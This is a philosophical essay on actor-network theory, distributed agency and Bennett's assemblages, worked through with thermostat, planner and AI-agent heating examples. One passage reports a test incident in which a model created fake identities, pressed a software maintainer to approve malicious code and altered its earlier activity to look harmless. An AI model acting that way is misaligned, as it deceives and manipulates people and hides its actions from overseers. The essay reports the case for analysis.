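# Actor-network theory, distributed agency and cognitive assemblages tested against goal-directed AI

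## What it means to say that a thing acts: a thermostat, a planner and an AI agent

Actor-network theory (ANT) is a sociological approach that explains events by tracing the associations among humans and nonhumans that produce them. Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law developed it in the 1980s, and in their studies a door-closer or a bed of scallops can be an actor alongside engineers and fishermen. The political theorist Jane Bennett has since extended agency to an electrical power grid, and the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles to the computers that manage a city's traffic. In *Accidental Agents*, Crowley connects the recent interest in "distributed" agency, shared by many people and things, with two loose tendencies in theory. New materialism treats matter as active in itself, and posthumanism denies humans a privileged place in the explanation of events.

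Most philosophers and sociologists have reserved the word for beings that do things on purpose. The disagreement had little practical importance while the nonhumans in question were door-closers, since nobody thought a door-closer wanted anything. Companies now sell software that takes a goal in plain language and works towards it over many steps, and they call it an agent. Latour and the others may have seen early that agency never belonged to humans alone, or their notion of it may be too minimal to distinguish a thermostat from a machine that plans.

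### The ordinary view

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* says that in a very broad sense agency is "virtually everywhere", because things that enter into causal relations can be said to act on each other. The usual sense is much narrower and covers only the performance of intentional actions. The encyclopedia's *Action* adds steps in between. A fire is active with respect to the log it burns, but ants that build a nest or a cat that stalks a bird act in a sense in which the fire does not. A tradition going back at least to Plato and Aristotle sets apart what human beings do intentionally, such as making a phone call or protesting an injustice.

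Philosophers usually approach the narrow sense through Ludwig Wittgenstein's question of what more there is to raising an arm than the arm going up. A sleeper's arm may go up because someone tickles him, but he has not done anything. The most widely accepted answer comes from Donald Davidson, who argued in 1963 that we explain an action by citing a desire for some end and a belief that the action will achieve it. Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Davidson had a good argument that this pair also causes the action. Larry may want a cream soda too, and know that Gus sells it, so either pair would make sense of the trip. If he went for the haircut, that was his real reason because it moved him to go. Elizabeth Anscombe gave an account that does not rest on causes. She held that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the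 question "Why?" applies, the sense that asks for the agent's reasons.

On Davidson's account, people can do things without meaning to. Suppose someone flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar. The person has alerted the burglar, because the same event was intentional under another description, flipping the switch. Davidson concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature". That makes the wiring and the bulb part of nature's contribution, and this is where ANT's objection begins.

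A reason can cause a movement, however, without making it intentional. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes that letting go would do it. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. They cause the movement, yet he does not let go intentionally. A common fix to the causal account is to require that the movement also respond to circumstances while it happens. If the rope had been stickier, the climber's hand would have slipped in the same way, whereas a man who meant to let go would have adjusted.

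Sociology's classic definition of action comes from Max Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, which counts as action all human behaviour to which the acting individual attaches a subjective meaning. A woodcutter may swing an axe for a wage, for firewood, for recreation or to work off a rage, and the sociologist explains the act by finding out which reason applies. Weber held that we can understand a machine only through the purposes people had in making and using it. He treated natural events that serve no one's purpose as stimuli, or as circumstances that help or hinder action. The sea's incursion at the Dollart in the twelfth century, for example, may have set off important migrations, but it was not an action. He also conceded that the line between meaningful action and merely reactive behaviour "cannot be sharply drawn empirically", since a great deal of traditional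 conduct lies between the two.

Philosophers have worried that this asks too much. A bacterium regulates its exchanges with its surroundings to stay alive, without any mental picture of a goal. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, call this "minimal agency". Their definition requires a metabolism, which excludes machines. Others would include machines more easily. Daniel Dennett holds that it is appropriate to attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Realists also require the system to have internal states with the right contents.

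The ordinary view comes in stricter and looser versions, but in all of them a hammer does not act. Yet tools like hammers affect what people end up doing, and even what they set out to do. In a dialogue in *Reassembling the social* (Latour, 2005), a professor insists to a student that no tool is a mere tool. Tools "always modify the goals you had in mind", he says, and that is what "actor" means. An artist who switches from lead pencil to charcoal soon finds herself making a different drawing, and explaining that drawing only by her intentions leaves out the charcoal's effect.

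### Three ways to heat a house

A home heating example makes the disagreement between these views concrete. The thermostat follows one rule: it switches the heating on when the temperature falls below 19.5 °C, switches it off when the temperature rises above 20.5 °C, and otherwise leaves it as it is. It corrects a present error, and has no clock or access to the price of electricity.

The planner has a different job. It must keep the house between 19 and 21 °C at the least cost, and its data include the tariff, under which power costs four times as much from 17:00 to 20:00 as at other times. It also contains a model of the house, that is, an estimate of how the temperature will respond to heating. Suppose that the house loses two-thirds of a degree an hour with the heating off and gains a degree an hour with it on (a real house loses heat faster when it is warmer, which I leave out of the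 sum). In steps of a quarter of an hour the model is then

$$T_{t+1} = T_t - \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{5}{12}\,u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is 1 if the heating is on and 0 if it is off. The planner looks for the sequence of ons and offs that minimises $\sum_t p_t u_t$, with a price $p_t$ of 4 in the expensive hours and 1 otherwise, while $T_t$ stays between 19 and 21. Let both devices start at 16:00 with the house at 20 °C and the heating off, and require the planner to have the house back at 20 °C by 21:00.

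| Time | House with thermostat | House with planner |
|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | 20.0 °C, heating off | 20.0 °C, heating goes on |
| 16:45 | 19.5 °C, heating goes on | 20.75 °C, on |
| 17:00 | 19.75 °C, on | 21.0 °C, heating goes off |
| 17:45 | 20.5 °C, heating goes off | 20.5 °C, off |
| 19:15 | 19.5 °C, heating goes on | 19.5 °C, off |
| 20:00 | 20.25 °C, on | 19.0 °C, heating goes on |
| 20:15 | 20.5 °C, heating goes off | 19.25 °C, on |
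| 21:00 | 20.0 °C, off | 20.0 °C, heating goes off |

Both houses get two hours of heating and finish at the same temperature. An hour of heating costs 1 at the ordinary rate and 4 in the expensive period. The thermostat runs the heating for an hour and a half in the expensive period, so its bill is 0.5 + 1.5 × 4 = 6.5. The planner's bill is 2. It preheats the house at 16:00, when the temperature is still fine, because the house would otherwise need more heating at the higher rate after 17:00.

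Between 17:45 and 19:15 the two houses are at the same temperature and both have their heating off. During that time, one can tell the devices apart only by looking inside them or changing something. If the expensive hours move to the morning, for instance, the planner preheats the house before breakfast, while the thermostat carries on as before. Both are to some extent goal-directed systems, meaning that their behaviour is well explained by an outcome they tend to bring about and would adapt to keep bringing about. The thermostat adapts a little, by heating for longer if someone leaves a window open. This is guidance, which Davidson's climber lacked, although he had reasons and the thermostat has none. Formal ways to test and grade such differences come later.

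Both devices are easy to explain on Weber's view. People want to be warm and to save money, and they built and installed the devices as means to those ends.

The third case is an AI agent with a written instruction from the tenant, "keep the house comfortable and cut the bill". It might preheat at 16:00 like the planner. It might also compare suppliers and switch the household to another tariff, or write to the landlord about the draughty windows. Nobody gave it a list of these options or told it what "comfortable" means. The planner could not have written the letter however long it ran, because it can only choose between on and off. For Weber, the letter makes sense as a means to the tenant's end, but the tenant may never have thought of writing and may be annoyed to find out. Anscombe's question "Why?" has an obvious answer here, "to get the windows fixed and lower the bill", but it is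 unclear whose reason this is.

### What an AI agent consists of

The central part of the agent is a language model, a very large mathematical function trained on text and other data that produces more text when given some. The model cannot read a thermometer by itself. The software around it, called the harness, supplies instructions, tools, a memory and a loop. At each turn the harness passes the model the tenant's request, a description of the available tools (read the temperature, set the heating, open a web page, send an e-mail) and a record of what has happened so far. If the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the harness reaches a limit. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*,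 describe the same arrangement as a foundation model, a general-purpose trained model, with "scaffolding" for reasoning, memory and tool use.

Computer scientists have never agreed on how much a thing must do to count as an agent. Among the seven definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect, the one in Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which easily includes the thermostat. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues requires actions that keep contributing to goals over an extended period "without their behavior having been specified in advance". The AI agent meets this definition and the thermostat does not. The planner is debatable, because its programmer fixed the method and the menu but not the schedule. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel prefer to grade systems on autonomy, efficacy,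 goal complexity and generality, and they say that an AI agent need not have mental states like a human being's. Lawyers use the word differently. In law, an agent acts on behalf of someone else, called a principal, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) compares AI agents with this older practice of delegation. In the legal sense, the interesting question about the letter to the landlord would be whether the tenant had authorised it.

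Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, gives an example of what agents could do by late 2026, disclosed by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities. During cyber-security testing, Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that Fourie describes as unreleased, researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Fourie takes this as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which are goals that nobody programmed but that help a system reach its programmed goals. The evidence is indeed anecdotal, since the account is second-hand and concerns one model under test conditions, but it does establish that an agent's possible actions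 extend well beyond the planner's list and include dealings with people.

The episode is hard to describe without words that imply intention. "Tried to" and "to make it look harmless" are phrases we use for someone with a purpose, and a realist about mental states would say that we have not yet justified using them here. Whether present agents really plan and hold goals is an empirical question, and this report discusses the evidence later.

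### Two tempting answers

In *With AI, It Seems a Fact*, an editorial in a journal of business anthropology, the anthropologists Vangkilde, Breslin and Lex (2026) write that AI "appears to have finally made it an indisputable fact that things act back". On this view, AI vindicates the people who attributed agency to nonhumans. Markelj and Celis Bueno (2025) similarly complain in *Vectoral Agents* that courts, elections and wages still rest on the assumption that only humans are sovereign agents, long after philosophers and artists began arguing for the agency of technical systems, animals and inorganic matter. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) applies actor-network theory to AI agents that interact with one another. It treats all entities as actants of equal analytical importance and attributes harmful outcomes of these interactions to the whole network, not only to human programming or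 intent.

The vindication seems odd to me, though. If door-closers were actors all along, we should not have needed AI agents to prove it, and their arrival should not change much. Some people who work with ANT say this. *Reassembling Agency* (2025), a study of AI in science, presents AI as a continuation of long-standing patterns in how scientists use their tools.

The opposite answer is that AI shows the word "agency" is used too broadly. Hornborg (2017), in *Artifacts have consequences, not agency*, objected to this broad use before the current AI agents existed. He argues that ANT and its relatives dissolve the distinction between subject and object, without which one cannot expose exploitative relations of power. A reader persuaded by Hornborg may conclude that the planner and the AI agent show a difference that a vocabulary in which everything acts cannot express. The same objection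 can also be made against the AI industry. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) calls much of "agentic AI" a sophisticated facade that only appears goal-directed, and reserves true agency for living organisms. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) concedes that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans, and adopts a "functional" definition based on generating actions towards an objective. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), by contrast, faults the ordinary view of agency for depending on mental states, since AI systems visibly behave like agents although no one has established that they have such states.

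Some of this disagreement is about the word "agency", and *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) rightly warns software engineers that philosophers use it differently. But some of it is about the systems themselves. The tenant who wonders whether the system will write to the landlord again next month is asking what it will do, and no definition of agency will tell her.

There are several competing accounts of what acts in her house. Latour, Callon and Law call anything that makes a difference to what happens an actant, whatever it is made of. Bennett locates agency in assemblages, loose groupings of people, things and processes that produce effects none of them produces alone. Hayles distinguishes cognizers, which interpret information in a context that gives it meaning, from everything else, and she counts some machines as cognizers along with people. Defenders of asymmetry, such as Hornborg,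 hold that only some things act and that the others merely have consequences. Another view is that agency is something people ascribe. Timaite and Castelle, for example, contest the assumption in AI research that it is purely a property of an individual. Others treat goal-directedness as a testable property that comes in degrees, so an experiment might show how much the thermostat, the planner and the AI agent differ.

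## Actor-network theory: whatever makes a difference is an actor

Sociologists usually explain orderly behaviour by social ties and shared rules. Latour (1992), in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, argued that these are too weak to explain it. People forget and break rules, yet most still wear seat belts, and the doors of heated buildings mostly stay shut. He compared sociologists to cosmologists who add up the mass in the universe and find less than their theories require. He proposed that sociologists would find their own missing mass in hinges, seat belts, locks and road bumps. The argument for calling such things actors is that much of the behaviour can't be explained without them.

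### The seat belt and the door-closer

Latour describes a morning when he was in a bad mood and decided to drive without his seat belt. A red light flashed, a shrill alarm sounded, and after twenty seconds he gave in and fastened it. He could have put the belt on out of habit before the alarm, or engineers could have wired the ignition to a sensor in the belt so that the car would not start until he fastened it. In each case a policeman at the roadside would see a moving car with a belted driver, so Latour asks whether the morality is in the driver's nerves or in the car's wiring. He then has his mechanics disconnect the sensor, and the engineers respond with a belt that wraps itself around the driver when the door closes.

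A program of action persists through these changes. This is Latour's term for what an actant, or a chain of actants, is set to bring about. Here the program is "IF a car is moving, THEN the driver has a seat belt". An analyst finds it by writing out instructions that could replace the device. Anything that works against the program is an antiprogram, such as Latour's bad mood or his trip to the garage, and the parts of a device make sense as ways of countering antiprograms. The belt must hold firmly in a crash but otherwise let the driver reach the radio, and it must be quick to fasten and release. Latour compares studying only the mechanism to watching half the court in a tennis match. The program moves between the law, the alarm, the strap and the driver's habits, so he does not locate the good behaviour in any one of them.

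His longer example is the door of La Halle aux Cuirs, a building in Paris where a group of historians of science worked. People need a hole in the wall to get in and out, but an open hole lets in cold, noise and rats. Latour asks the reader to list in one column the work people would have to do without a door, such as knocking through the wall and bricking it up again at every visit, and in another what they actually do, which is push gently. The hinge accounts for the difference, and Latour calls this handing of a task to a device delegation. His general rule is that to know what a nonhuman does, we should imagine what other people or things would have to do if it were not there.

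But the hinge does not close the door, and visitors leave it open. The managers could train every visitor, or they could hire a porter and train only him. But a porter costs money and finds the job dull, and after two reliable months he may fail on the sixty-second day. Latour describes the human and nonhuman delegates in the same terms, but his comparison shows a difference between them. The porter needs supervision every day, whereas the hinge takes work once, at installation, and a little oil afterwards.

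A spring can replace the porter, but it slams the door. Regular visitors learn to go through quickly and keep their distance from one another, and newcomers get bloody noses. Latour, following the sociologist Madeleine Akrich, calls the behaviour a device imposes on people its prescription. A hydraulic closer is gentler, because its piston stores the energy of each visitor's push and releases it slowly. But it requires a strong push, which Latour's grandmother and small nephews could not manage, and it inconveniences anyone carrying packages. Nobody at the door decides to keep these people out. For this reason, Latour regards prescription as the moral dimension of mechanisms, and he thinks sociologists who study only people will miss it.

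One February, a door-closer's spring failed, though its piston still worked, and somebody put up a note that read "The Groom Is On Strike, For God's Sake, Keep The Door Closed" ("groom" is French for a door-closer). Latour defends the joke of treating the closer as a person, since people made it, it stands in for a person, and it shapes the people who pass through. His defense does not credit the closer with grievances. The editors who introduced a reprint of Latour's *Where Are the Missing Masses?* explained that actor-network theorists do not claim that machines think as people do or decide how to act.

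The substitution rule is the best tool in the chapter because we can apply it to a porter, a spring and a written notice without first deciding which of them can act. It is also a counterfactual, and Latour concedes in a note that the sociologist Harry Collins had pointed out dangers in using it that way. The rule measures the effort needed to replace something. On a calm day, a heavy stone propped against the door may do as much as the porter, so the two count equally under the rule for that day.

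Latour denies that a device does its job alone, though the rule can also be read that way. He describes a key from Berlin, made for apartment houses whose tenants forget to lock up behind them. A tenant who has unlocked the door cannot pull the key back out. She has to push it through the lock to the other side, and she can take it back only after turning it again, which locks the door. The key physically forces tenants to do what they could otherwise only be asked to do. But it works only if the tenant knows how to use it, and a malicious tenant can turn the lock while the door is open so that the door can no longer close. Latour concludes that any artifact is only a portion of a program of action.

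### Actors and actants

A door-closer's spring and a porter can do the same job, so Latour needed a word that covers both. He borrowed "actant" from semiotics, the study of signs and stories. An actant is anything that acts, while an actor is whatever an account presents as the source of the action. The apparent source may contribute nothing. For example, a sixteenth-century roasting spit in the old hospital at Beaune has a little mechanical man, le Petit Bertrand, who appears to turn it by a handle, but a heavy stone, wound up by the cook, turns the spit.

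In *Reassembling the Social*, Latour generalises the definition to anything that changes a state of affairs by making a difference. Such a thing is an actor, or an actant if nobody has yet given it a recognisable shape. Something qualifies if it makes a difference to the course of some other agent's action and some trial would allow an observer to detect that difference. Anyone who doubts that objects qualify has to maintain that hitting a nail with a hammer is the same activity as hitting it without one.

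Latour sees many ways a thing can influence an action without fully causing it. It may allow, encourage, suggest or block the action. A hammer can therefore be an actor without being the cause of the hitting. Latour objects to Weber's definition of action because it requires a subjective meaning, which leaves no room for these kinds of influence. He thinks that sociologists who restrict action in advance to what people do intentionally decide who takes part before looking.

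### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

Scallops are a harder case than doors and belts in one respect, because nobody designed them. In *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, Callon (1986) used them to show that the method also works on nature. He followed three marine researchers who tried to restock St Brieuc Bay, in Brittany, during the 1970s. Starfish, hard winters and year-round dredging had nearly wiped out the stock at Brest, and catches at St Brieuc were falling too. In Japan, the researchers had seen larvae fix themselves to collectors hung in the sea, where they grew out of reach of predators until they were big enough for farmers to sow on the sea bed. Nobody knew whether the French species, *Pecten maximus*, would do the same.

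Callon set himself three rules. He would not fix the participants' identities while they were still disputing them, and he would draw no boundary in advance between natural and social events. The third rule, generalized symmetry, required him to describe the technical and social sides of the story in the same vocabulary. It extends the sociologist David Bloor's principle that rival scientific views should be explained in the same terms. Callon chose the vocabulary of translation, the process in which participants settle who each of them is and what each can do. He admits that another observer could choose a different vocabulary, and that his account is no more or less valid than theirs. He divides translation into four stages, which may overlap.

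In problematization, the researchers made themselves indispensable. They reduced the problem to whether *Pecten maximus* anchors itself, and they assigned everyone a role in relation to that question. They defined the fishermen as people who overfished for quick profit but understood their long-term interests, other scientists as people who knew little about scallops and wished to know more, and the scallops as creatures that would accept a shelter if they had one. Each group could get what it wanted only if the researchers answered their question, so Callon calls the question an obligatory passage point.

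Interessement is the work of holding the others to these roles. Callon traces the word to its Latin roots, meaning "to be in between", because the researchers had to place something between their allies and everyone else with a claim on them. For the larvae, they used a towline with collectors, which were fine-meshed bags with something inside to cling to. The bags let water through, kept out starfish, and protected the larvae from strong currents and the fishermen's dredges. For the fishermen's representatives, the researchers held a series of meetings and showed graphs of the falling stock, and for scientific colleagues they gave conference papers.

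Successful interessement leads to enrolment, in which the participants take up their roles. The researchers' hardest negotiations were with the scallops. Of six towlines, four worked properly before other factors intervened. Larvae anchored better in the inner bay, where the tides were weaker, and more often in the five metres above the sea floor. Young scallops grew more slowly on straw, broom and vegetable horsehair, which packed too tightly for water to flow through. Scientific colleagues accepted the number of anchored larvae as sufficient on condition that the researchers acknowledged earlier work. The fishermen's representatives agreed without discussion.

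The last stage, mobilization, concerns who speaks for whom. A few larvae on a collector stood for all the scallops in the bay, and a few delegates stood for the fishermen. Callon compares counting the larvae with counting votes. In both cases a few individuals come forward, someone counts them, and a spokesman gains the right to speak for a silent mass. Three researchers thus came to speak for the scallops, fishermen and specialists. Representation can fail, and in this case the project eventually failed. Some collectors had caught no larvae, and the numbers never reached Japanese levels.

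Callon writes that the collectors would have been useless if the larvae had "refused" to anchor (the quotation marks are his). In his scheme, any participant can accept the role that somebody has defined for it, or refuse it by turning out to have a different identity or different goals. A larva refuses when it does not do what the researchers' plan requires, however it comes to behave that way. Callon says that the scallops "want" to survive no matter what mechanism explains the impulse, and that the fishermen want to preserve their livelihoods whatever their reasons. He can describe both in the same words mainly because he leaves out the fishermen's reasons, so he does not need to attribute reasons to the scallops.

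Describing larvae and fishermen in the same terms is defensible for the question Callon was asking. The project depended on both, and an account that gave plans only to the fishermen would have treated the larvae as background. His comparison of larvae attaching to collectors with fishermen voting for delegates is weaker. He calls the symmetry "perfect", but the fishermen could have told a researcher that their delegates had misrepresented them, while the larvae could only fail to attach. He partly concedes this when he says that speaking for beings without language takes much more elaborate adjustment.

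### The citizen with a gun

*On Technical Mediation* (Latour, 1994) uses the American debate over firearms to examine how people assign responsibility when a person and a thing act together. Opponents of unrestricted sales say that guns kill people, because the weapon turns a law-abiding citizen into a danger. The National Rifle Association replies that people kill people, and that a gun is a neutral tool which a good person will use well. Both sides assume that either the gun or the person has a fixed character before the person picks up the gun.

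Latour denies this. As the online course provider FutureLearn summarizes his analysis, the person is different with the gun and the gun is different with the person. Their meeting translates the original program of action into a new one. A man who meant only to hurt somebody may mean to kill once he holds a gun. Speed bumps are a milder example, since they make drivers slow down to protect their suspension when they ought to do so to protect pedestrians. In a companion paper of the same year, Latour proposed replacing the two extremes, the pure human and the pure object, with a continual exchange of properties and competences between them.

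Latour concludes that purposeful action is a property of institutions and apparatuses, and that neither objects nor human beings have it by themselves. A flight needs pilots, mechanics, runways, fuel contracts and air-traffic control, so on this view the airline flies, not the Boeing. Purposeful action requires more than making a difference, which a hinge can do. Latour's claim also reverses the ordinary view that an airline has purposes only because people in it do. The airline suits his claim because no single person could fly a scheduled service, but his gun example fits less well because one man can form the intention to shoot. The gun may explain why he formed that intention without having the intention itself.

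### What symmetry does and does not claim

In *Reassembling the Social*, Latour rejects as absurd the conclusion, common among readers of these cases, that ANT makes people and things equal. Being symmetric, he explains, means only not imposing in advance a false asymmetry between human intention and a material world of causes. He gives the example of a historian who explains a battle by imagining the soldiers naked on one side and a heap of tanks, rifles, uniforms and paperwork on the other, and then looks for the relation between the two. The soldiers and their equipment were never separate in this way, so no theory of the relation between them would help.

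Latour accepts that people and objects differ. He cites with approval a psychological finding that two-month-old babies can tell intentional movements from unintentional ones, but adds that "a difference is not a divide". The differences are part of his argument. A shepherd who puts up a barbed-wire fence can go home with her dog because the wire keeps the sheep in more persistently than barking does. If things worked in the same way as social skills, nobody would gain anything by using them. He came to regret the word "symmetry" because it led readers to think he wanted to study nature and society side by side, when he wanted to abandon both as ready-made categories. He and Callon argued with Collins and Steven Yearley over whether one can describe without assuming the asymmetry, a dispute that belongs with the case against ANT.

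Latour replaces the distinction between humans and things with one between intermediaries and mediators. An intermediary passes on force or meaning without changing it, so its input is enough to predict its output. A mediator changes what passes through it, so its input is a poor guide to its output. Silk is an intermediary if it merely displays a class difference that exists anyway. It is a mediator if the class difference could not have existed without the feel and sparkle of silk as against nylon. A thing can also switch roles, as in Latour's example of a working computer, a complicated intermediary that becomes a mediator when it breaks down. The example is dated, because an AI agent can be a mediator even when it works. The tenant's instruction was a poor guide to the letter that her agent might write to the landlord.

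Latour pairs this definition, which would otherwise admit almost anything, with a demand for evidence. For him, an agency that makes no difference, leaves no trace and appears in no account is not an agency. He aims this mainly at colleagues who invoke hidden social forces. The demand is hard to meet for objects, because people stop noticing them when they work well. Researchers therefore study them when they are conspicuous, for instance in an engineer's workshop, in the hands of a clumsy beginner, or after an accident. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up over Texas, investigators had to trace the many people, parts and procedures involved in what had been a smoothly working instrument.

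A trace is always something done. In the lecture *How Better to Register the Agency of Things*, Latour distinguishes a performance, which an observer records before knowing what the thing is, from a competence, which the observer ascribes to it once its nature seems settled. Everyone can predict that absorbent cotton will soak up water, but people handling an unfamiliar material for the first time have only a list of what it has done so far. Latour treats this as a difference of timing. ANT stays with the earlier moment, so it describes how a thing behaves under trial before crediting it with an ability, let alone an intention.

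### How many kinds of agency

In these cases, "agency" refers to several kinds of contribution that a thing can make. *Actor–Network Theory and methodology* (Sayes, 2014) distinguishes four. Latour (2014), in *A useful clarification about non-humans and ANT*, called the article "very balanced", and David Banks quotes its scheme at length in his review for the website The Society Pages.

Latour argues that the most basic contribution of objects is to make a lasting human society possible. He draws on the work of the primatologist Shirley Strum, who found that the baboons she studied had to maintain their relationships continually by grooming and exchanging favours. Humans can leave part of this work to walls, contracts and locks, which keep working without constant attention. The comparison is suggestive, but baboons also lack language, so it cannot show how much of the difference comes from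 objects.

Sayes next treats nonhumans as mediators, which bring competences into a group and require new ones of its members, as the slamming door required visitors to be quick. Nonhumans can also belong to moral and political associations without having a will or morals of their own, because moral choice is shaped by things like speed bumps as well as by reasoning, norms and the threat of punishment. Finally, a nonhuman can gather actors from different times and places. Whoever opens the door in Paris is dealing with engineers who left long ago. One door-closer can contribute in all these ways at once, so Sayes has classified roles rather than types of object.

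They rest on what Sayes calls a "minimal conception of agency", which covers whatever makes or promotes a difference in another entity or in a network. It involves no intention, subjectivity or free will. *Actor-network theory and ethnography*, an article on research into medical education, gives the example of diagnosing a fever with a thermometer. The diagnosis comes out of the relations between a patient who feels ill, the thermometer, its battery and some knowledge of normal temperatures, although the thermometer neither puts itself in the patient's mouth nor decides whether they have a fever.

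Sayes defends this thin notion of agency by reading ANT as a method. On this reading, "nonhumans have agency" is an instruction to researchers not to exclude anything from the account too early, and it leaves open what any particular nonhuman is like. This answers the charge that ANT gives a hammer a mind. But Sayes acknowledges that a method that postpones every general claim cannot supply a general account of how humans and nonhumans differ across times and places. Banks considers this a fatal flaw, especially for anyone who wants to study domination. Replying under the review, Sayes agreed that ANT makes it impossible to ask which individuals or groups are responsible for a moral or political arrangement.

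The minimal notion of an actor does not distinguish a thing that keeps a condition steady from one that intends to. Late in his life, Latour drew such a distinction in work with the earth-system scientist Timothy Lenton on the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things help to regulate the Earth and keep it habitable. In "Gaia 2.0" (*Science*, 2018), they argued that this regulation had gone on for billions of years without foresight or planning by organisms. Humans have begun to understand their effect on the planet, so deliberate self-regulation has become possible, which Lenton and Latour regarded as a new state of Gaia. They still treated microbes as having agency, but they distinguished regulation without foresight from regulation by beings who know what they are doing. The heating planner does not fit clearly into either category, because it looks ahead but nobody has reason to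 think that it is aware of anything.

### The two heating devices in ANT's terms

An ANT researcher in the two houses would start with the substitution rule. Without the thermostat, somebody would have to watch a thermometer all evening and go to the heating controls four times. A person replacing the planner would also make four trips and could ignore the thermometer between them, but would first have to read the tariff, estimate how fast the house cools and work out the whole schedule. The tasks delegated to the two devices are therefore different, and the researcher can show this without claiming anything about what goes on inside either one.

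The devices also prescribe different things to the tenant. The thermostat leaves her free to open a window, but the planner's schedule works only if she keeps the windows shut, because it lets the house cool to exactly 19 °C at 20:00 and any extra heat loss would take it below the limit. An open window is an antiprogram, and a programmer might respond to it with another sensor. While everything works, both devices are intermediaries, because someone who knows the temperature and the rule can predict the thermostat, and someone who also knows the tariff and the model of the house can predict the planner. Either could become a mediator after a breakdown or a change of supplier.

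The longest part of the description would be about the electricity company, which charges more in the early evening because it wants households to use less power then. This aim is also a program of action. In the house with the thermostat, it reaches the tenant only through the bill, where the tenant may or may not notice it. In the other house, the planner translates the price into a schedule that keeps the heating off throughout the expensive hours. In ANT terms, the planner therefore connects the heating to more actors than the thermostat does. Whether this is enough to distinguish a planner from a thermostat is a question for later. By Latour's argument about institutions, the purpose of staying warm cheaply would belong to the tenant, the planner, the meter and the company's tariff together.

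## Jane Bennett's vital materialism: agency spread across assemblages

ANT mostly attributes agency to things that people have put to work, like the door-closer, or have tried to recruit, like the scallops. Jane Bennett starts with things nobody wants. In *Vibrant Matter*, Bennett (2010) describes a June morning in Baltimore when she came upon a plastic work glove, a mat of oak pollen, a dead rat, a bottle cap and a stick on the grate of a storm drain. At first she saw them as rubbish, significant only as traces of a workman, a litterer and a rat-poisoner. Then the objects began to hold her attention for their own sake. The rat repelled her, the litter dismayed her, and she glimpsed a vitality in things she normally thought of as inert.

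She calls this thing-power, the ability of inanimate things to act and produce effects beyond the meanings and purposes people give them. The storm drain is poor evidence for it, because the effects she reports there were mostly on her, and she admits that reading Thoreau had prepared her to notice them. The garbage hills of New Jersey, which she takes from the writer Robert Sullivan, are a better example, because they have effects whether or not anyone is there to be moved by them. Microbes inside them give off methane and carbon dioxide, and after rain a black liquid containing arsenic, cyanide and lead seeps towards the groundwater.

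Bennett also has a political motive. Her "hunch" is that people who picture matter as dead find it easier to ruin the planet. She therefore deliberately overemphasises what nonhumans contribute and recommends "a bit of anthropomorphism" as a corrective. She holds that vitality belongs to matter itself, including metal and electricity, and does not come from a spirit or life force that enters from outside. This is a claim about what matter is, and it is bolder than ANT needs. Sayes could defend ANT as a method that leaves open what any nonhuman is like.

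### From things to assemblages

Bennett soon finds thing-power inadequate, because it suggests a solid object acting by itself, and she holds that an actant never really acts alone. She turns instead to the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who thought that each thing strives, as far as it can, to persevere in its being. He called this striving conatus and ascribed it even to a falling stone, which strives to keep moving. In a simple body, conatus amounts to inertia. A complex body must keep its parts in a certain relation of movement and rest. Other bodies keep disturbing that relation, so it has to seek new encounters to compensate. Bennett concludes that bodies gain power by joining with bodies of other kinds.

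Her word for such a union, assemblage, comes from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. No member directs an assemblage, though some have much more influence than others. Each member keeps its own tendencies, which may pull against the group, and every assemblage eventually ends. Bennett credits the joint effects to the grouping as well as to its members, and she calls this distributive agency. Her own book is one of her examples. Her memories and intentions contributed to its sentences, as did her intestinal bacteria, eyeglasses, blood sugar and a plastic keyboard.

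### The blackout of August 2003

Bennett's main case is the power failure of 14 August 2003 in the United States and Canada, which she first wrote about in a 2005 article. She describes the grid as a volatile mix of coal, sweat, computer programs, profit motives, nuclear fuel, economic theory, wire and wood, among other things. In her telling, several generators in Ohio and Michigan shut down for initially unrelated reasons, and the flow of current shifted. A brush fire and contact between wires and trees then put lines out of action. Other lines overloaded until one power plant after another disconnected from the grid, with twenty generators along Lake Erie dropping out in a single minute.

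She gives most attention to reactive power. In an alternating-current grid, voltage and current rise and fall in waves. When the waves are in step, they deliver active power, the kind that lights a lamp. Motors in refrigerators and air conditioners also draw reactive power, for which the waves are out of step. Reactive power does not turn the motor, but it sustains the voltage the whole system depends on. Bennett traces its shortage to a 1992 change in United States law, whose drafters did not expect this result. The change allowed companies to buy electricity from distant plants. Long-distance trade put heavier loads on the lines, which then used up more reactive power. Power plants had no financial reason to make more of it, since doing so left them with less active power to sell.

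She also gives electricity a role. After lines along the southern shore of Lake Erie disconnected, the current reversed direction and ran in a giant loop through New York and Ontario into Michigan. She writes that electricity sometimes "chooses its path on the spot".

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force investigated the failure for both governments, and its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) agrees with Bennett's account on the scale. About 50 million people lost power, some parts of the United States waited four days to get it back, and estimates of the American cost ran from 4 to 10 billion dollars.

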